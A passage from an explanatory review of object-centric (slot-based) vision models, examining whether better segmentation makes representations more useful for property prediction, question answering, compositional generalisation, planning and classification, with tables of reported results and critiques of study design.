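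However, these eight networks are not independent learners, since all are vision transformers of about the same size that learned from photographs people took. Some also learned from captions or category names. Human annotators marked the objects in the tests, and the researchers used those annotations to train the probes or select the heads. The results show that the objects people mark are easy to recover from these networks, but other ways of dividing the photographs might be just as easy to recover.

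The agreement is moderate evidence that objects are useful in many kinds of training, but much weaker evidence that any good learner would find them. The networks may also have relied on easy cues, since even the identical zebras and blobs stood out from their backgrounds. A harder test would repeat the matched comparison with camouflaged objects and networks of different architectures.

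## Whether better segmentation makes representations more useful

Ordinary networks already contain much of the information about individual objects, so the case for slots depends on whether they make that information easier to use. Most benchmarks score the masks instead of testing this, on the assumption that a model with better masks also has more useful slots. The assumption is plausible, because a slot that mixes a sphere with half a cube will describe both badly, but a slot with a perfect mask may still leave out the object's material.

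To test the assumption, researchers use the same approach as with linear probes, but on many models and often with harder tasks. They train a second network (the reader) on each model's frozen vectors, then check whether models with higher segmentation scores also do better on the task.

### Reading an object's properties from its slot

*Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning* tests whether better segmentation makes representations more useful, using 250 models. It compares MONet, GENESIS, Slot Attention and SPACE with two autoencoders that represent the whole scene as a single vector, on CLEVR, Multi-dSprites, Tetrominoes, Objects Room and ShapeStacks. For each frozen model, small prediction models learned from its representations of 10,000 images to predict each object's shape, colour, size, position and other properties.

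ARI correlated strongly with the readers' accuracy for every dataset and property. Two overlap scores, one of them equivalent to mBO, correlated with accuracy on some datasets but not others. This may be because researchers usually compute ARI without the background. A slot that covers a red cube and a stretch of floor has a loose mask, but a reader can still predict the cube's color from it.

Lower reconstruction error also correlated with better predictions, though generally less strongly than higher ARI did. When Papa and colleagues repeated the test with painted textures, ARI still correlated strongly with prediction accuracy, but reconstruction error correlated only weakly. The test covered only properties that the new textures left unchanged, so a model could blur the textures without losing accuracy.

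The single-vector autoencoders usually did worse than the slot models, but not always by much. Larger readers often failed to close the gap.

These correlations are partly built into the test, because the renderer's list of objects determines both the true masks and the properties the reader has to predict. A model that gave each visible face of a cube its own slot and described every face accurately would lose points on ARI for splitting the cube. It would probably lose points on property prediction too, because no single slot would contain the whole cube's shape and size. The researchers acknowledge that faces and edges could be treated as the objects instead. The correlations therefore don't show that the renderer's list is the most useful way to divide the scene, since both scores measure agreement with that list.

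### Changing one object or the whole scene

The same researchers tested whether slots keep objects separate when a scene contains something unfamiliar. They gave one object a new colour, repainted it in the style of Hokusai's *The Great Wave off Kanagawa*, or added a triangle to scenes that had never contained one. New colours and shapes hardly affected segmentation in most cases, but new textures sometimes lowered ARI moderately.

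Predictions for the altered object often became much worse, but those for the unchanged objects stayed about as accurate as before, which is good evidence that the slots are separate. Retraining the reader on the altered scenes barely helped, so the altered object's slot had probably lost the information the reader needed.

Changes to the whole scene had more varied effects. Covering part of the image with a grey square or adding more objects to CLEVR scenes reduced ARI only slightly, while cropping and enlarging the image often reduced it considerably. Property prediction got worse in many of these tests, including some where the masks remained good, so a model can still separate objects when its representations of them have become unreliable.

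### Answering questions about a scene

Questions such as "Are there fewer spheres than large cylinders?" require counting and comparing objects. In *Exploring the Effectiveness of Object-Centric Representations in Visual Question Answering*, Karimi Mamaghan, Papa and colleagues (2024) trained 684 transformers, here called readers, on such questions, using 15 kinds of image representation. Each reader received the image vectors and the words of the question. The table gives the percentage of questions that the largest readers, which had 15 layers, answered correctly. DINOSAURv2 is DINOSAUR with DINOv2 features.

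| Representation | Form | CLEVR6 | Multi-dSprites | ClevrTex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 256 patch vectors | 98.9 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| DINOSAURv2 | Slots | 94.3 | 94.4 | 93.9 |
| STEVE | Slots | 96.5 | 97.9 | 86.8 |
| Slot Attention, deeper encoder | Slots | 96.2 | 91.6 | 67.6 |
| Slot Attention | Slots | 92.5 | 95.4 | 55.3 |
| SPACE | Slots | 96.8 | 90.0 | 54.2 |
| Variational autoencoder | Single vector | 54.5 | 76.8 | 51.9 |

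Segmentation quality was a poor predictor of question-answering accuracy. On ClevrTex, Slot Attention with the deeper encoder had the second-highest FG-ARI of the slot models but answered only 67.6 per cent of questions correctly, while STEVE, which segmented the scenes poorly, answered 86.8 per cent correctly. The relationship between reconstruction error and accuracy was reversed on ClevrTex, where models that reconstructed images less accurately tended to answer better.

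Mask quality may still matter. The comparison includes only a few slot models with three runs each, and most of the correlations were not statistically significant. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues also kept only the stable STEVE runs with the best segmentation and reconstruction, which removed some of the variation needed to detect a correlation. Their results do show that FG-ARI is unreliable for choosing between models of different designs.

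Differences in what the models reconstruct may explain why the correlation weakened. The four slot models in the property-prediction study all reconstruct pixels, so their slots must encode each object's colour, whereas DINOSAURv2 reconstructs DINOv2 features. On CLEVR6 it answered 96.8 per cent of questions about an object's shape correctly, but only 63.0 per cent of those about its colour. Readers that received the DINOv2 features themselves answered 99.7 per cent of the colour questions correctly, so the slots had lost information that the features contained. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues attribute DINOSAURv2's weak results on CLEVR6 to its sensitivity to settings, but its colour scores on Multi-dSprites were low too. SAVi's slots also lost colour information when SAVi predicted motion.

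Models whose vectors gave accurate object properties also tended to answer questions well, and property prediction was a much better guide to question-answering performance than segmentation was. Training a reader to predict properties took about a hundredth as long as training one to answer questions.

The main advantage of slots over patch vectors was that smaller downstream models could use them. With two-layer downstream models, DINOSAURv2 beat DINOv2 on ClevrTex, Multi-dSprites and GQA, a set of questions about photographs. With five layers, DINOv2 nearly matched DINOSAURv2. On VQA-v2, another set of questions about photographs, two-layer models scored 61.3 per cent with DINOSAURv2 and 58.4 per cent with DINOv2.

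A single vector for the whole image did much worse. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues gave the variational autoencoder a 20-layer reader, eight times as many images and five times as much training as Slot Attention with a two-layer reader, but the autoencoder still did worse. DINOv2's patch vectors did well without slots, though, so a scene may need several vectors but not necessarily one for each object.

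### Unseen combinations of properties

Researchers had hoped that slots would help with new combinations of properties. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* tests this with questions about rendered scenes. Its version of ClevrTex has 192 kinds of object, each a combination of shape, size and material. The study reserved 20 per cent of the kinds for testing and trained on 80 ("easy"), 40 ("medium") or 20 per cent ("hard"). The table gives accuracy on the reserved kinds, in per cent.

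| Representation | Vectors | Easy, 2-layer reader | Medium, 2-layer | Hard, 2-layer | Easy, 5-layer reader | Medium, 5-layer | Hard, 5-layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 256 | 69.5 | 58.8 | 50.0 | 85.4 | 70.3 | 55.4 |
| DINOv2, reduced by a learned attention layer | 7 | 68.3 | 54.0 | 47.7 | 78.9 | 67.9 | 53.7 |
| DINOv2, reduced by k-means | 7 | 53.0 | 49.7 | 46.9 | 52.8 | 49.0 | 46.3 |
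| DINOSAURv2 | 7 | 76.5 | 71.1 | 55.6 | 82.5 | 73.3 | 55.5 |

With the small reader, slots did better than DINOv2 at every level of difficulty, by up to 12.3 points. With the larger reader, DINOv2 was ahead on the easy version and the two were level on the hard one. The differences were smaller on MOVi-C and on Super-CLEVR, whose objects are vehicles. There, slots ranged from 0.3 points behind to 1.6 ahead with the small reader, and from 3.5 behind to 0.4 ahead with the larger one.

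The k-means results are further evidence that accurate masks don't guarantee a useful representation. Clustering DINO features had earlier given masks on MOVi-C that overlapped the objects nearly as well as DINOSAUR's, but seven k-means clusters did much worse as a representation than seven slots, including on MOVi-C. A cluster is only an average of patch vectors, whereas a slot is trained to keep enough information to reconstruct them.

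Slots also reduced the computation needed by the downstream model. On the easy version of Super-CLEVR, DINOv2 needed 1.5 times as much computation to match DINOSAURv2's best score, and three times as much to exceed it by 3.5 points. These figures cover only the downstream model. DINOSAURv2 also has to run DINOv2 to produce slots, and the researchers trained a new slot model for each set of scenes. This extra training on the rendered images may account for some of DINOSAURv2's advantage.

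The researchers also gave a reader model the true properties of every object, which is an ideal object-centric representation. It answered almost every ClevrTex question correctly after training on the easy version, but struggled to reach 80 per cent after training on the hard one. Separating objects and describing them accurately is therefore not enough for generalising to new combinations. The reader also has to learn a rule that covers the new combinations, and it may not do so if it has trained on too few combinations.

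### Planning with slots

Planning is a test of usefulness that depends less on the renderer's list of properties, because success means completing a task rather than naming those properties. A planner compares possible actions using a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. An object-centric world model predicts how each slot will change.

In *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026) trained a separate world model on slots from each of several successive stages in the training of SlotContrast, keeping the rest of the system the same. In PushT, where an agent pushes a T-shaped block towards a goal, the success rate had a correlation of 0.96 with FG-ARI and 0.94 with mBO. The gains levelled off once the slots separated the objects well. In OGBench-Cube, a three-dimensional task, they levelled off early.

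The correlation is close to perfect, but it comes from comparing one model at different stages of training. Later stages have better masks, and their slots probably also contain more information and change more predictably. Any of these could have improved planning. The comparison also avoids the design differences that weakened the correlation in question answering.

VideoSAUR split objects between slots and mixed them with the background, yet planning with its slots succeeded in 74.7 per cent of PushT trials, compared with 84.7 per cent for SlotContrast. VideoSAUR's success rate rose to 85.3 per cent when the system also received measurements of the agent's position and learned to predict hidden slots from the others. Poor masks therefore lowered planning success, but extra information and training made up for the loss.

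Nazirjonov and colleagues then changed the appearance of the objects. The slot model kept the highest success rates, but DINO-WM, which plans directly with DINOv2 patch vectors, was similarly robust. A third model, which learned its own single-vector representation from scratch, failed badly. The pretrained features therefore seem to matter more than the slots for robustness to changes in appearance. All three models failed when an object's shape changed, because a new shape moves differently when pushed.

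In reinforcement learning, the benefit of slots seems to depend on the task. According to *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, a 2023 study by Yoon and colleagues found that slots help mostly when a task requires reasoning about relations between interacting objects. In *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues (2026) report that their system had a higher average score across eight tasks than rival methods early in training. The system combines the chosen action with every slot and learns how relevant each slot is to the decision. They used different slot models for different tasks, so the result doesn't show which properties of the slots helped.

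### OCCAM: segment the image, then encode each object

A network trained to segment images may make slots unnecessary if the goal is good masks. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* that such networks have largely achieved the field's original aim of representing objects separately. They compared slot models with two segmenters, HQES and Segment Anything, neither of which had been trained on the test scenes. On MOVi-E, the best slot model, FT-DINOSAUR, had an FG-ARI of 71.1 per cent and an mBO of 29.9. HQES scored 87.2 and 63.8, and Segment Anything scored 84.7 and 69.7.

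Their procedure, OCCAM, turns masks into object representations in four steps:

1. A segmenter divides the image into masks.
2. For each mask, OCCAM replaces everything outside it with grey, crops the image to the mask and enlarges the result.
3. An ordinary image network, such as CLIP, encodes each crop separately.
4. OCCAM chooses the crop that seems to show the main object and classifies it.

Rubinstein and colleagues tested OCCAM on photographs with misleading backgrounds, such as a water bird on land. In one version, they used the crop about which a group of five classifiers was least uncertain. In the other, they used the crop for which the classifier gave the correct answer the highest probability, which requires knowing the answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent, which for Waterbirds is the accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background.

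| Source of masks | How OCCAM chose the crop | Waterbirds | ImageNet-9 | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (CLIP on the whole image) | – | 83.6 | 91.9 | 17.6 |
| FT-DINOSAUR | Least uncertainty | 83.8 | 84.0 | 52.4 |
| HQES | Least uncertainty | 86.8 | 88.6 | 60.4 |
| FT-DINOSAUR | Correct answer known | 92.1 | 93.8 | 57.7 |
| HQES | Correct answer known | 96.0 | 95.2 | 68.0 |

The headline results use the correct answer to choose the crop. This can inflate accuracy, because it gives the classifier several chances to be right. For example, if an image had ten crops and the classifier had an independent 10 per cent chance of naming the correct class for each, at least one would be right in about 65 per cent of images. Rubinstein and colleagues present this version as a measure of crop quality, not as a practical method, and argue that with HQES it comes close to classifying the true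 main object.

Without the correct label, OCCAM still helped greatly on ImageNet-D, but on ImageNet-9 it did worse than CLIP given the whole image. Rubinstein and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the right object remains unsolved.

HQES masks gave better results than FT-DINOSAUR masks in every comparison in the table, so better segmentation was more useful here. But OCCAM keeps only FT-DINOSAUR's masks and discards its slot vectors, so the experiment shows which masks are better for cropping without testing whether a slot describes an object better than an encoded crop does. Mask quality also matters more for cropping than for slots, because a loose mask lets the misleading background back into the image.

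### What the segmenters learned from people

These segmenters did not discover objects by themselves, which is the strongest objection to saying that the original goal has been met. HQES trained on 118,000 photographs from COCO, in which people had outlined the objects, and 33,000 from EntitySeg, which also have masks. Segment Anything trained on 11 million images with masks made with human help. Rubinstein and colleagues call HQES "sample-efficient" because it needed only 151,000 images, but all of those images came with object masks.

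FT-DINOSAUR learned its slots from the same COCO photographs without the outlines. The two systems differ in other ways, including their design and the additional EntitySeg images, so the outlines may not explain the whole gap in their scores. Even so, human-drawn outlines directly specify what counts as an object, which unsupervised methods are supposed to discover without that help.

Rubinstein and colleagues reply that object-centric learning need not be strictly unsupervised and should use all available data. They point out that infants also learn from motion, depth and other senses, not just from still images. This is a good argument for training on video or depth, but a weaker one for training on human masks, because infants don't get millions of outlined objects to learn from.

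How much the objection matters depends on the purpose. Someone building a robot can reasonably use the best segmenter available, provided it divides scenes into objects that suit the task. For the natural abstraction hypothesis, the segmenters' success is weak evidence, because it shows that a network can learn from human examples to divide scenes as humans do. The planning results are more relevant, since SlotContrast was trained without masks and its slots became more useful as they matched the block, the agent and the goal more closely. But PushT contains only these few things, and its designers had already decided which of them mattered.
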